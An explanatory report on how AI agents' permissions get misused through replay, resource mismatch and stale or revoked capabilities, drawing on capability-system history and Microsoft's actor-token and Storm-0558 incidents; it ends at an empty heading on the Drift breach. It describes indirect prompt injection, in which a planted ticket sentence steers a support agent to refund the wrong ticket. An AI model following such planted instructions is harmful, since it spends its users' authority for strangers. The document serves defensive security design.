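# Replayed, stale and misdirected permissions: attacks on the authorization of AI agents

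## How agents hold permission, and three ways to misuse it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model might read a customer's complaint, look up the order and ask for a refund. Each step is a tool call, a request to an outside service that the model writes as text, with arguments. An agent needs permission for these calls, and it usually relies on permission that somebody gave earlier by clicking "approve", connecting an account or writing a policy. The attacks and accidents described here are possible because time passes between when permission is given and when the action takes effect. The permission is genuine, but it is used more often than its giver meant, on a different object, or after the giver has revoked it.

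### From a proposal to a payment

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) describes an agent that breaks the user's request into sub-goals, plans a series of actions and turns each action into a tool call, choosing the next one based on what has happened so far. Suppose an employee asks an online shop's AI support agent to settle a complaint, and the model outputs a call to a refund tool with ticket 42 and $500 as the arguments. This output is only a proposal, so no money has moved yet. The software around the model passes the call to the tool gateway, which decides whether to let it through. If the gateway does, the call reaches the payment service, which moves the money.

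The payment service here is the sink, the component that makes an effect lasting. A database or a mail server can also be a sink. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term "commit boundary" for the last point at which the system can still withhold the effect. Once a payment passes that point, it is too late to refuse it, and someone has to get the money back.

A user issues the permission on an approval screen, or an authorization server (a service that hands out credentials with the user's consent) issues it on her behalf. The agent's software stores it and presents it along with the call. The gateway, the sink, or both then check it. In many agents, this checking is weak. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, object that agents commonly merge choosing an action with authorizing it, because credentials often stay valid for the whole session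 and are attached to whatever call the model picks. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement in which the model never receives credentials for the refund or payment service. The model only proposes actions, and a separate executor performs an effect only when given a token issued for that particular action.

### Capabilities and tokens

These systems combine two traditions of recording permissions. The older one comes from operating systems and uses capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and permits stated operations on it. Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*. Programs can pass capabilities to each other but cannot alter or forge them, so the system can treat possession of one as proof of the right to use the object. A program whose only capability names ticket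 42 cannot even express a refund on ticket 99.

Web services mostly use access tokens instead. An access token is a credential that an authorization server issues and a program presents to a service to gain access. Its scope is the kinds of operation it permits, such as reading mail. Its audience is the service it was issued for, and no other service should accept it. Its expiry is the time it stops working, and revocation means withdrawing it before then. Delegation means passing a permission, or part of one, to another program.

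A scope usually specifies a kind of operation but not the individual object, so a token for "refunds" covers ticket 99 as well as ticket 42. Several recent agent designs try to specify the object too, by issuing capabilities as tokens. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), for example, describes a signed record that holds the agent's identity, the authority that signed it, the target resource and the limits on access. An agent that hands part of its task to another agent issues a further token tied to its own, and the tokens form a chain.

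### One OAuth authorization, with values

OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets a user give one application access to her data in another without sharing her password. Much of what follows involves access tokens issued by OAuth authorization servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to servers that offer tools and data, also bases its authorization on OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs a user's photos from a photo-sharing site. If she gave the printing service her password, it could reach everything in her account, and she could cut it off only by changing the password, which would also cut off every other application using it. With OAuth, the exchange runs as follows (the values are Hardt's samples).

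1. The printing service sends the user's browser to the authorization server with its identifier, `s6BhdRkqt3`, a return address and the value `state=xyz`, which lets it match the reply to the request.
2. The user logs in at the authorization server and agrees. The server sends the browser back with the same `xyz` and an authorization code, `SplxlOBeZQQYbYS6WxSbIA`.
3. The printing service sends this code straight to the authorization server, together with its own credentials. The server verifies that it issued the code to this client, that the code is still valid and that the return address matches.
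4. The server answers with an access token, `2YotnFZFEjr1zCsicMWpAA`, a lifetime of 3,600 seconds and a refresh token, `tGzv3JOkF0XG5Qx2TlKWIA`.
5. The printing service presents the access token to the photo site, which validates it and hands over the photos.

A refresh token is a long-lived credential that the client uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again, so one click by the user can let the client keep its access long after the first hour. The client sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the photo site.

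The code can be used only once, while the access token can be used repeatedly until it expires. Hardt recommends a code lifetime of at most ten minutes, requires the server to refuse a second use, and advises it to revoke any tokens already issued from that code. The access token is typically a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, without proof that the holder is the party it was issued to.

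A companion specification with the same main title, Jones and Hardt's *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (2012), covers bearer tokens and the threats they create. One is token redirect, in which an attacker takes a token made for one server to another server that wrongly accepts it. The remedy is to name the intended server, or audience, in the token. Another is token replay, in which someone presents a token again, or a different party presents it, when that use was not intended. Jones and Hardt prescribe encrypted connections and lifetimes of an hour or less. Encryption makes the token harder to steal and the short lifetime limits the damage, but a thief can still use a stolen token until it expires. The photo site could hardly refuse a token it has already seen, since an honest client sends the same token with each request.

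### One refund, approved at 10:00

Now back to the support agent. At 10:00 a user approves one refund of $500 on ticket 42. At 10:05 she withdraws the approval. Three failures are possible:

- **Replay.** The agent pays the refund at 10:01 and pays it again at 10:02. The customer receives $1,000.
- **Resource mismatch.** At 10:03 the agent uses the approval to refund ticket 99. A resource mismatch is the use of a valid permission on a different object, account or service than the one it was given for.
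- **Stale capability.** The agent has paid nothing by 10:05, and pays at 10:06. A stale capability is a permission that still works although it was withdrawn or the facts it rested on have changed. (The customer might have returned the wrong goods, say, with nobody touching the approval at all.)

Suppose the agent carries out the approval with an ordinary one-hour access token, issued at 10:00 with a scope that covers refunds. The payment service correctly checks the token's audience, scope and expiry, but still makes every one of these payments. Comparing the user's decision with the token shows why.

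| Condition | What the user decided | What the token records |
|---|---|---|
| Who | this support agent | whoever holds the token |
| May do what | refund $500 | make refunds |
| To which object | ticket 42 | nothing |
| Until when | 10:05, when she withdrew it | 11:00 |
| How many times | once | nothing |

A simple model represents a permission as a tuple $(s, a, o, T, n)$, which specifies who may do what, to which object, until when and how many times. Here $T$ is the expiry or the moment of withdrawal, whichever comes first. A call at time $t$ has authority if its sender is $s$, its operation is $a$, its object is $o$, $t < T$, and fewer than $n$ uses have already gone through. All five conditions must hold when the effect happens. Each attack exploits a condition that nobody recorded, or that nobody checks at that moment.

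A longer token would fix only part of this. Whoever signs the token at 10:00 can include the agent, the operation, the amount, the ticket and the expiry, and any later tampering will invalidate the signature. But a token signed at 10:00 cannot record a withdrawal of permission at 10:05 or the number of refunds paid by 10:02. The checker needs a live record outside the token for these. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use the signature to protect the fixed claims and a gateway to check them against current revocations and remaining uses.

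Conversely, an approval can still be valid when the request targets the wrong ticket. Santos-Grueiro discusses a request that targets ticket 99 while its only justification covers ticket 42, and points out that the approval can be live and both tickets unchanged. A check that the approval is still valid would then pass, however fresh its information. Only comparing the request itself with what the user approved catches the error.

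### Checked at one time, used at another

The payment at 10:06 is an example of a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, a type much older than AI agents. MITRE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the flaw as checking the state of a resource before using it when that state can change in between and invalidate the check. In one of its examples, a program with full administrator rights checks whether a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. If an attacker replaces the file with a link to a protected one between those two steps, the program writes to the protected file, which the user had no permission to do. The refund goes wrong in the same way if the agent's software reads the approval at 10:04, finds it valid, and submits the payment at 10:06.

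Agents have such gaps between nearly all their steps. Lilienthal and Hong took tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tools, and kept the 66 that need at least two tool calls. Labelling them by hand, they found 56 in which a later call relies on something an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. These are openings for attack rather than successful attacks, and excluding single-call tasks raises the proportion. In the Slack tasks, the gap between the two calls averaged 1.7 seconds, mostly while the model interpreted the first result. Combining the two calls into one tool cut this to 0.07 seconds. MITRE's comment that narrowing the window makes an attack harder without removing the flaw applies here too. Where a person has to approve an action, the gap lasts minutes or hours, and combining tools will not shorten it. *The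 Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that researchers found the same race condition in ten open-source browser agents, since a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

This kind of race can also defeat a limit on how many times a permission can be used. A July 2026 advisory, listed in GCVE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, concerns an OAuth server package that was supposed to accept each authorization code only once. The package looked up the code and deleted it in separate steps, so two requests arriving together could both find the code before either had deleted it, and both could redeem it. The fix, as with the late refund, is to make the check and the use one indivisible operation.

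### Why agents sharpen the problem

Conventional software also retries requests, and payment services have a standard defence against duplicates. The client attaches an idempotency key, a label that lets the service perform repeated copies of a request only once. This works well when a programmer wrote the retry, because the program can resend the old request with its old label. A model that has lost track of an outcome may instead plan again and compose a new call, perhaps with differently worded arguments. Unless something outside the model connects the new call to the old approval, the call gets a new label, and the payment service has no basis for treating it as a copy.

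Agents also work in ways that make the remaining conditions harder to meet. When one agent delegates to another, both may hold the same approval and be able to use it. Two agents running in parallel can both find an approval unused, like the two requests for one OAuth code. A long plan lengthens the time between reading an approval and acting on it, and an agent that resumes after a crash may act on an approval it read before the crash.

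Agents also read text written by strangers. A customer can put a sentence into ticket 42 asking for the refund to go to ticket 99, and the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao stress that such an attack need not get past any authorization check, because it redirects an agent that already has the authority. The agent becomes a "confused deputy", a program led to use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

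Not all of these failures require a manipulated model. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with confirmation for one $500 transfer. The issuer creates a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost, so the agent asks again. If the issuer tracks only the old token, it creates a new one, and a second $500 is sent. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay. It can happen without a stolen token, a planted instruction or any bad intention in the model. A better-behaved model might ask less often, but it still couldn't tell from a missing reply whether the money had been sent.

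## Confused deputies and revocation in capability operating systems

A support agent is a confused deputy if it refunds ticket 99 because a customer told it to in a message. The term comes from an accident on a shared computer in the 1970s. The proposed solution, the capability, had been invented about ten years earlier.

Dennis and Van Horn designed capabilities for a hypothetical supervisor, the core of an operating system that runs many people's programs at once. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, they wanted one mechanism to handle sharing, protection, debugging and the naming of objects. Each computation has a list of capabilities, which it can change only through the supervisor. Each entry points to an object, such as a block of memory, and gives the operations allowed on it, such as reading but not writing. The computation refers to the object by the entry's number, so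 a request to read through entry 3 both identifies the object and supplies the permission.

Many other operating systems separate a file's name from the permission to open it. Each file has an access control list of the users who may open it. When a program asks for the file by name, the operating system checks whether the program, or the user it runs for, is on the list. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, point out that the name carries no authority, so a program can take a file's name from one party and open the file with permission it got from another. They call permission "ambient" when a program uses it without selecting it.

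### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He calls it nearly true, with inessential details changed. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that turns source code into something the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Hardy's team wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write them to a file in that directory, `(SYSX)STAT`. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing information, in `(SYSX)BILL`.

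Users could ask the compiler for debugging output and name the file that should receive it. One user had learned the name `(SYSX)BILL` and supplied that. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked it to open the file for writing. The operating system found the license and opened the file, and the debugging text replaced the billing information.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
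| May this user run the compiler? | Yes, it was there for users |
| May a user choose where debugging output goes? | Yes, that was a feature |
| May the compiler write to files in SYSX? | Yes, so that it could save its statistics |
| May this user write to `(SYSX)BILL`? | Nobody checked |

Hardy rejects three obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users have good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when programmers wrote the output code, and some users might have legitimate access to files in it. It could refuse only `(SYSX)BILL`, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one was added. The output code was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare granted the license, even though the code had not changed.

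According to Hardy, the compiler had permission from two sources, the user and the license, but could not indicate which one it meant to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose. A compiler that used the user's authority to open the debugging file would then correctly fail on `(SYSX)BILL`. But some applications soon needed more than two sources, and the fix did not extend in any obvious way to permissions other than file access. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, with fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them down.

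With capabilities, the compiler writes statistics through a capability it holds for the statistics file, and writes debugging output through one the user supplies for the output file. A user without write access to the billing file has no capability for that file to give the compiler, and typing its name doesn't help because the compiler no longer turns names into files. Designation (which object) and authority (the right to use it) come together from the same party, so the missing check in the table becomes unnecessary. Hardy's company later built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle.

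The support agent is in the compiler's position if it holds a general refund token and takes the ticket number from a customer's message. If it instead receives a capability for ticket 42 along with the complaint, a message that mentions ticket 99 doesn't give it permission to refund that ticket.

### Mistakes that remain possible

A capability proves that its holder may use an object, but not that the holder meant to use that one. Suppose a billing clerk with write access to `(SYSX)BILL` hands the compiler the capability for that file by mistake. The compiler overwrites the file, and checking the clerk's permission would not have prevented it. Similarly, a supervisor who can refund both ticket 42 and ticket 99 might attach the capability for ticket 99 to the complaint about ticket 42.

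The compiler may also pick the wrong capability. It now holds two, and a bug could send the debugging text into the statistics file. Miller and colleagues compare this to a person who tries every key on her ring until one opens a locked door, and who may therefore open it with a key she received for another purpose. They advise labeling each key with its purpose on receipt, which is possible only if the key arrives with the request it belongs to.

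An agent handling complaints might hold capabilities for thirty tickets. If the model chooses which one to use, a sentence planted in ticket 42 can steer it to the capability for ticket 99, and the payment service will refund ticket 99 because the capability it receives is genuine. The software around the model could prevent this by exposing one ticket's capability at a time, but in a task that involves two tickets, the model would again have to choose between capabilities.

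### Switching a capability off

The user who withdrew her approval at 10:05 has a different problem, because by then she may not know where all the copies of the capability are. Programs can copy capabilities, pass them on and save them in long-term storage, where, as *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* notes, they outlive the process that created them.

Redell's doctoral thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974), considers several ways to deal with copies of a capability. A program's controller could search the program's memory and weaken the capability wherever it appears, but copies may move during the search or may already have reached other programs. The system could forbid copying, but then a program could not pass the capability in a call. The object's owner could change the object's internal identifier, but this would disable every outstanding capability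 for it, including those of people whose access the owner wanted to keep.

Redell's approach is indirection. The grantor keeps the real capability and gives the recipient a capability for a go-between, which passes each request on to the object until the grantor switches the go-between off. Redell calls a program that does this a "caretaker" and treats it as a standard device of his time. Miller and colleagues describe the arrangement as a pair of objects, a forwarder for the recipient and a switch that the grantor keeps.

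Suppose the user has a capability to refund ticket 42. At 10:00 she creates a forwarder, F, keeps the switch and gives F to the support agent, which saves a copy in its notes. The agent delegates the payment to a second agent. To keep a switch of its own, it creates another forwarder, G, which passes requests to F, and hands over G. As long as nobody has paid the refund, access changes like this:

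| Time | Event | Support agent, through F | Second agent, through G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Both forwarders are on | can refund | can refund |
| 10:03 | The support agent switches off G | can refund | cannot |
| 10:05 | The user switches off F | cannot | cannot |

The copy in the notes also stops working at 10:05, because it is a copy of F. Even if the support agent had left G on, the user's switch would have stopped the second agent, because every request through G has to pass through F. The user does not need to know that G exists. Redell calls this case subletting.

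A caretaker can also enforce rules that the system lacks. For example, a caretaker that shuts itself off after one refund would block the second payment at 10:02, provided that it uses up the permission and forwards the request in one indivisible step. It would not prevent semantic replay, which uses a newly issued permission.

The grantor has to decide at the start whether a capability will be revocable. If the user hands over the direct capability at 10:00, she cannot revoke it at 10:05. Redell acknowledges this as a valid complaint and recommends granting a revocable capability whenever there is any doubt about the recipient.

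Each forwarder also adds a step to every request. When the caretaker is a full program, calling it can take far longer than the memory access it guards, and the recipient may need a different instruction to reach the object. Redell therefore replaces the program with a passive record that the system follows automatically, and then builds revocation into the system's own tables. Fast hardware can then cache where recently used chains lead, so that most requests skip the extra steps. Because a cached route also skips the switch, the revoke operation in Redell's design has to clear every cached route to the object, including those of users whose access has not changed.

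### A refund already in progress

Revocation does not undo earlier uses of a permission. Redell works through the awkward case in which a permission is revoked between check and use. In the refund example, the payment service could check the permission at 10:04:59 and find it valid. At 10:05:00 the user switches it off, looks at the ticket and sees no refund. At 10:05:01 the service pays, so to her it looks as if the payment went through after the revocation had worked.

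In Redell's remedy, the service locks the ticket, checks the permission while holding the lock, and releases the lock only after paying. If the user revokes permission between the check and the payment, she can't view the ticket until the service releases the lock, and then she sees the refund. The $500 may still leave a moment after she revoked permission, but the outcome is the same as if the payment had come just before she revoked it, and nobody can tell the two cases apart except by measuring the delay.

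Redell observes that once permissions can be revoked, checking them as part of the call, before the service takes the lock, is not very useful. A tool gateway makes this kind of early check when it checks an approval and then forwards the call to a separate payment service.

### The objection that capabilities cannot be revoked or confined

Many researchers long believed that no design could make capabilities revocable or stop them from spreading. Preventing the spread is part of confinement, which means keeping what a program holds from reaching outsiders. Miller and colleagues quote a series of such claims, from a 1984 paper by Boebert to a 2001 paper by Chander, Dean and Mitchell, which called revocation "infeasible".

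Boebert's argument concerns a system with two levels of secrecy. Alice works at the low level and Bob at the high one. Bob may read low files but must never write to them, since he could leak secrets that way. Alice has a capability to write to a low file, and she stores that capability in the file as if it were ordinary data. Bob reads the file, obtains the capability and can copy secrets to Alice's level.

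Miller and colleagues agree that the attack works in the system Boebert described, but reply that most capability systems work differently. In KeyKOS and EROS, the operating system keeps capabilities apart from data, and reading a capability out of storage requires a different permission from reading text. If Bob's permission for the low file covers only data, he cannot obtain the capability Alice put there. In addition, Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she already has one for reaching him. A group of programs with no path to the outside therefore cannot leak permissions.

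On revocation, they concede that Alice cannot take the forwarder F away from Bob, but she can end his access by making F useless. Cohen and Jefferson's *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* supports this reply with mechanisms for both revocation and confinement in Hydra, a capability system from Carnegie Mellon. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* attributes the supposed proofs of impossibility to an analysis that considered only how access rights were arranged between programs, and not what a forwarder does when it receives a request.

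This answer is convincing for operating systems of that design, but it depends on what counts as a capability. Miller and colleagues use the word only for references that the system protects and that holders can pass on only through existing connections. They accept that both complaints are true of capabilities that work like ordinary keys, which a holder can copy and give to anyone.

### When the capability is a string of data

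Confinement largely fails to carry over to access tokens, which are much closer to copyable keys. Redell could dismiss one worry about leaks because sending someone the bits of a capability did not send the capability. Anyone who has the bits of a bearer token can use it, and an agent can write them into an email, a log or the arguments of a tool call. Boebert's attack also works, because any file that stores text can store a token. A service can require proof that the sender is the party the token was issued to, so that a leaked copy is useless by itself, but that party can still make requests on an outsider's behalf.

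Miller and colleagues examined SPKI, a format for signed certificates that state the resource and the kind of access. It resembles later signed tokens such as macaroons. They classify SPKI as revocable but not confinable. Revocation is mostly theoretical, because it relies on a program that holds one certificate and forwards requests made with another, and they had not heard of anyone doing this.

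The server determines whether designation and authority stay together. A signed token can name ticket 42, but the tool call usually has its own argument for the ticket number, and the two can differ. A server that verifies the signature and then takes the ticket number from the argument makes the same mistake as Hardy's compiler. The server must either use the ticket number in the token or compare the two and refuse the call if they differ. Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained.

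Revocation carries over best, because a forwarder can run on a server. The token for ticket 42 can be a random string that refers to an entry in the payment service's table. The service looks up the entry each time the token is used, so deleting the entry disables every copy of the token. A token that the service checks only by its signature and expiry has no forwarder in its path, so it keeps working until it expires at 11:00.

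Redell's extra lookup happened inside one computer, but a service that relies on someone else's table has to send a request over the network, which is slower. Its designers also have to decide whether to pay a refund when no answer comes, since refusing blocks legitimate refunds and paying lets revoked ones through. Each server can reduce the traffic by storing recent answers for a while, much as Redell's hardware remembered routes. Redell could clear those routes as part of the revocation. With a dozen servers, the notice may reach each at a different time, and a server that misses it will keep paying revoked refunds until its stored answer expires.

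## Microsoft's actor tokens: accepted in the wrong tenant and impossible to revoke

A cloud service runs the same software for many customers, so it has to check that each permission belongs to the customer whose data it opens. In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found that an interface to Microsoft's Entra ID did not do this check properly. The flaw is publicly listed as CVE-2025-55241.

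Organizations use Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory, to manage the accounts people use to sign in to Microsoft 365, the Azure cloud and other software. Each organization has a tenant, a separate area that holds its users, groups, applications and access policies. A Global Admin can change anything in one tenant but should have no power over any other. Mollema recounts in *One Token to rule them all* that he could obtain a token in his own test tenant and use it to act as any user, including a Global Admin, in almost any other tenant. The probable exceptions were tenants in national clouds, which are separate deployments with their own signing keys. He could not test those.

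### A token for programs that act for users

Microsoft's programs often fetch data from each other on a user's behalf. Microsoft's *OAuth 2.0 Authentication Protocol* (2015), a specification for its SharePoint document service, gives the example of a server that requests a user's assigned tasks from a mail server. The mail server must identify both the calling program and the user it is acting for.

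The protocol puts these two facts in separate tokens. Microsoft's *2.2 Message Syntax*, from a similar specification for the Exchange mail service, calls them the actor token and the outer token. The actor token identifies the program and is signed. The outer token names the user and contains the actor token. The calling program writes the outer token, which is unsigned.

Mollema studied the actor tokens that Entra ID issued to Exchange. Each token identified Exchange, the target service and the tenant, and expired after 24 hours. A field set to true allowed Exchange to act for users. Other companies' programs could also get actor tokens, but with that field set to false. Exchange could use one token to act as Alice at 10:01 and as Bob at 10:02, without contacting Entra ID again or proving that either had asked for anything.

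Kannan (2025), a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, describes this kind of arrangement in *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access*. He calls it high-privileged access and warns that it raises the risk when a service is compromised or a token is exposed. Anyone else who held the actor token could also choose which user to impersonate. A tenant's administrators could obtain actor tokens by storing a credential for Exchange in the tenant, an option that originally served organizations running some of their own mail servers.

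### Which tenant the token came from

Mollema sent his requests to the Azure AD Graph, an older interface for reading and changing the contents of a tenant. Entra ID had issued his actor token for his own tenant, A. In one test he named another tenant, B, in the unsigned outer token and expected the interface to refuse the request. Instead, it returned an error because the user did not exist in tenant B, which meant that it had accepted the token and looked up the user. When he named a user who did exist there, it returned tenant B's data.

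Microsoft's *3.1.5 Message Processing Events and Sequencing Rules* lists the checks a service should make in the SharePoint version of the protocol. Azure AD Graph may have followed different rules, but the list is a good guide to what each check can establish about a request from tenant A for data in tenant B.

1. A certificate that the service trusts must have signed the token. Entra ID did sign the actor token, so the request passes. The signature covers nothing in the outer token.
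2. The token must identify a user. The request passes again, since the caller can write in any user it likes.
3. The issuer of the outer token must match the program identified in the actor token. This prevents one program from borrowing another's actor token, but a caller with a token for Exchange can present itself as Exchange.
4. The audience must contain the right service, host and realm, and the realm must match that of the requested resource. Realm is Microsoft's word for an administrative boundary, here the tenant. This check should stop the request.

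The fourth check is useful only if the service reads the tenant from the signed token. Both tokens have an audience field, and the SharePoint rules do not specify which one to compare. A service that uses the outer token's field compares the requested tenant with whatever the caller wrote, and the two will always match. It is not public whether Azure AD Graph compared the wrong field or made no comparison. Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's Security Response Center told The Stack, a technology news site, only that the company had changed the code in "the vulnerable validation logic".

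In the terms of the refund example, this was a resource mismatch. The permission covered users in tenant A, but the interface applied it to users in tenant B. Looking up the user could not replace the missing check, because it showed only that the user existed in tenant B, not that anyone there had authorized the caller.

Comparing the tenants confines the token to tenant A, but its holder can still act as anyone there. Requiring signed proof that the user had signed in would prevent that too, and a caller in tenant A could not get such proof for a user in tenant B. This requirement would also break jobs that run while no user is present, so those jobs would need their own narrow permissions.

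### Twenty-four hours without a switch

Other properties of actor tokens gave customers little chance of noticing or stopping an attack. Entra ID kept no log when it issued one, and any log would have been in tenant A, where the victim could not see it. Programs wrote the outer tokens without contacting Entra ID, so those left no record either. Conditional Access, the rules an organization can use to require, say, a second login step, did not apply. Actor tokens also had nothing like the switch in Redell's caretaker, so nobody could revoke one during its 24 hours.

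The Azure AD Graph also did not log individual requests. An attacker could therefore have copied personal details, group memberships, security policies and recovery keys for encrypted disks without leaving a trace in the victim's tenant. Changes usually produced an audit entry, but under the account name of the Global Admin the attacker was impersonating. Mollema noticed that these entries paired the administrator's account name with the display name of Exchange, and published a search for that mismatch.

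Revocation alone would not have protected tenant B, because its administrators could not have known that the token existed and the attacker could have requested another from tenant A. Revocation matters more when a token leaks. If an outsider had stolen an actor token from Exchange, the administrators of the affected tenant could only have waited for it to expire, even if they had detected the theft within minutes.

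The damage could outlast the token's one-day lifetime, because an attacker acting as a Global Admin could create a new administrator account and keep using it. A short lifetime is therefore much weaker protection for a token that can change permissions than for one that can only read photos.

### Report, repair and score

Mollema reported the flaw on the day he found it. His timeline and Microsoft's revision history give the following sequence for 2025:

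| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 14 | Mollema reports the flaw and Microsoft opens a case |
| July 15 | Mollema sends details of the impact, and Microsoft asks him to stop testing |
| July 17 | Microsoft deploys a fix worldwide |
| July 23 | Microsoft confirms that the fix has resolved the problem |
| August 6 | Microsoft stops issuing actor tokens for the Azure AD Graph to callers using credentials stored in a tenant |
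| September 4 | Microsoft publishes the CVE |
| September 17 | Mollema publishes his account |
| September 18 | Microsoft raises the severity score |

The August change restricted actor tokens for the Azure AD Graph to Microsoft's internal services. Actor tokens still exist, and Mollema complains that Microsoft does not disclose how many services use them. Microsoft was already reducing their use. Six days before Mollema's report, Kannan wrote that more than 200 engineers had worked on removing high-privileged access and dealt with over 1,000 cases. For example, an application that needs access to particular SharePoint sites now gets permission for those sites instead of all of them.

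Microsoft was also already retiring the faulty interface. According to krbash (2025), in *Important Update*, a post on Microsoft's Entra blog, the retirement began in September 2024, and customers were to move their applications off the interface before September 2025. Microsoft had also recognized the general danger. In April, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID to Disable Service Principal-Less Authentication* (2025) reported that Microsoft planned to block a different route, by which an application can authenticate in a tenant where nobody has registered it. Microsoft said attackers could abuse this route if the receiving services "perform incomplete validations". It had found no such gap on that route and wanted to prevent a future one. Mollema found incomplete validation in the interface being retired, which Microsoft was still running while it waited for customers to move.

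OpenCVE's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), which tracks changes to the vulnerability's record, shows that its severity was first scored 9.0 out of 10, on the assumption that an attack would be complex. The day after Mollema published, Microsoft changed the complexity from high to low in its own advisory, also titled *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), raising the score to 10.0. The lower complexity fits Mollema's statement to The Stack that an attacker who knew the procedure could trivially get such a token in a trial tenant.

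Nobody has reported a real attack. The advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, and Gallagher said that Microsoft found no evidence of abuse. MITRE's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), the official catalogue entry, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that a proof of concept exists, which refers to Mollema's demonstration. SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise* reports that neither Microsoft nor Mollema found signs of exploitation, but Mollema's account relies on Microsoft's internal telemetry, so the two findings are hardly independent. Microsoft has not described what that telemetry would have captured. Customers can search their audit logs for suspicious changes, but they have no comparable way to check whether someone read their data.

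### The consumer key that opened enterprise mail

Two years earlier, attackers had exploited a similar failure by Microsoft to tell its customers apart. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, read mail at 22 organizations and in more than 500 individual accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, lists the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China among the victims. The attackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

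They had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, which let them forge tokens with mathematically valid signatures. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so altogether that year after the process contributed to a large outage. Its staff received no automatic alert that an old key was still active.

Even an active consumer key should have worked only for consumer mail. Microsoft kept separate signing keys for consumer and enterprise accounts, but at customers' request it set up a single address where software could look up the current keys for both. It did not adequately update the code libraries that were supposed to tell the two kinds apart, so enterprise mail accepted tokens signed with either. The software checked that a listed key had signed the token, but not that the key was valid for enterprise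 accounts such as those of State Department employees.

Storm-0558 forged tokens with a stolen key, while Entra ID issued the token that Mollema used. Better protection of signing keys might have stopped the first attack but would not have stopped the second. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the key had been stolen. Microsoft had pursued 46 hypotheses and had said publicly that the key most probably escaped in a file saved after a system crash. It later acknowledged that it had never found a crash file containing the key.

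Microsoft did have a way to revoke credentials in 2023, though a crude one. It invalidated the key and cleared stored data in other systems so that they would stop honoring credentials derived from it. Redell's design required the same clearing for cached routes. Microsoft then updated the faulty libraries so that a consumer key would no longer give access to enterprise data.

The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for an enhanced log of mailbox access and had written its own alert for unusual entries. British victims lacked that log, which made it harder for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to check Microsoft's account of earlier activity. Mollema knew of no tenant that had an equivalent log for reads through the Azure AD Graph.

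### One agent service, many customers

A company that runs AI agents for many customers can make the same mistake. Suppose it handles complaints for two online shops, A and B, and each has a ticket 42. Shop A approves a $500 refund. The agent then calls the payment service but, because of a bug or a sentence planted in a message, names shop B as the customer. The company has signed the call, the payment service trusts the company, and shop B has a ticket 42, so the refund is paid with shop B's money even though only shop A approved it.

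The object in a permission therefore has to include the shop as well as the ticket, as in "ticket 42 at shop A". The payment service should take both from the approval, not from the model's arguments, and before debiting an account it should check that the shop owns it. Binding the token to an audience is not enough, because the audience is the payment service, which both shops use.

The company could give each shop its own signing key, so that a credential for shop A would not work for shop B. This limits the damage if one key leaks, but adds more keys to store and replace. The payment service would also still have to check that each credential was signed with the right shop's key. Microsoft had separate keys for consumers and enterprises in 2023, but the separation failed because the receiving software treated the two sets as interchangeable.

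The payment service cannot refuse every request that crosses a customer boundary, because some are legitimate. For instance, shop B might hire an agent that belongs to shop A. Shop B's approval would then have to name both the agent and the data it may use. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, McGuinness (2026) notes that agents increasingly act for people across organizational boundaries, and that existing specifications offer no consistent way to represent this across different kinds of token. A shared format would help the payment service identify which shop gave the approval, but its programmers would still have to write the comparison.

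## The Drift breach: stolen tokens of a chat agent and over 700 potentially affected organisations

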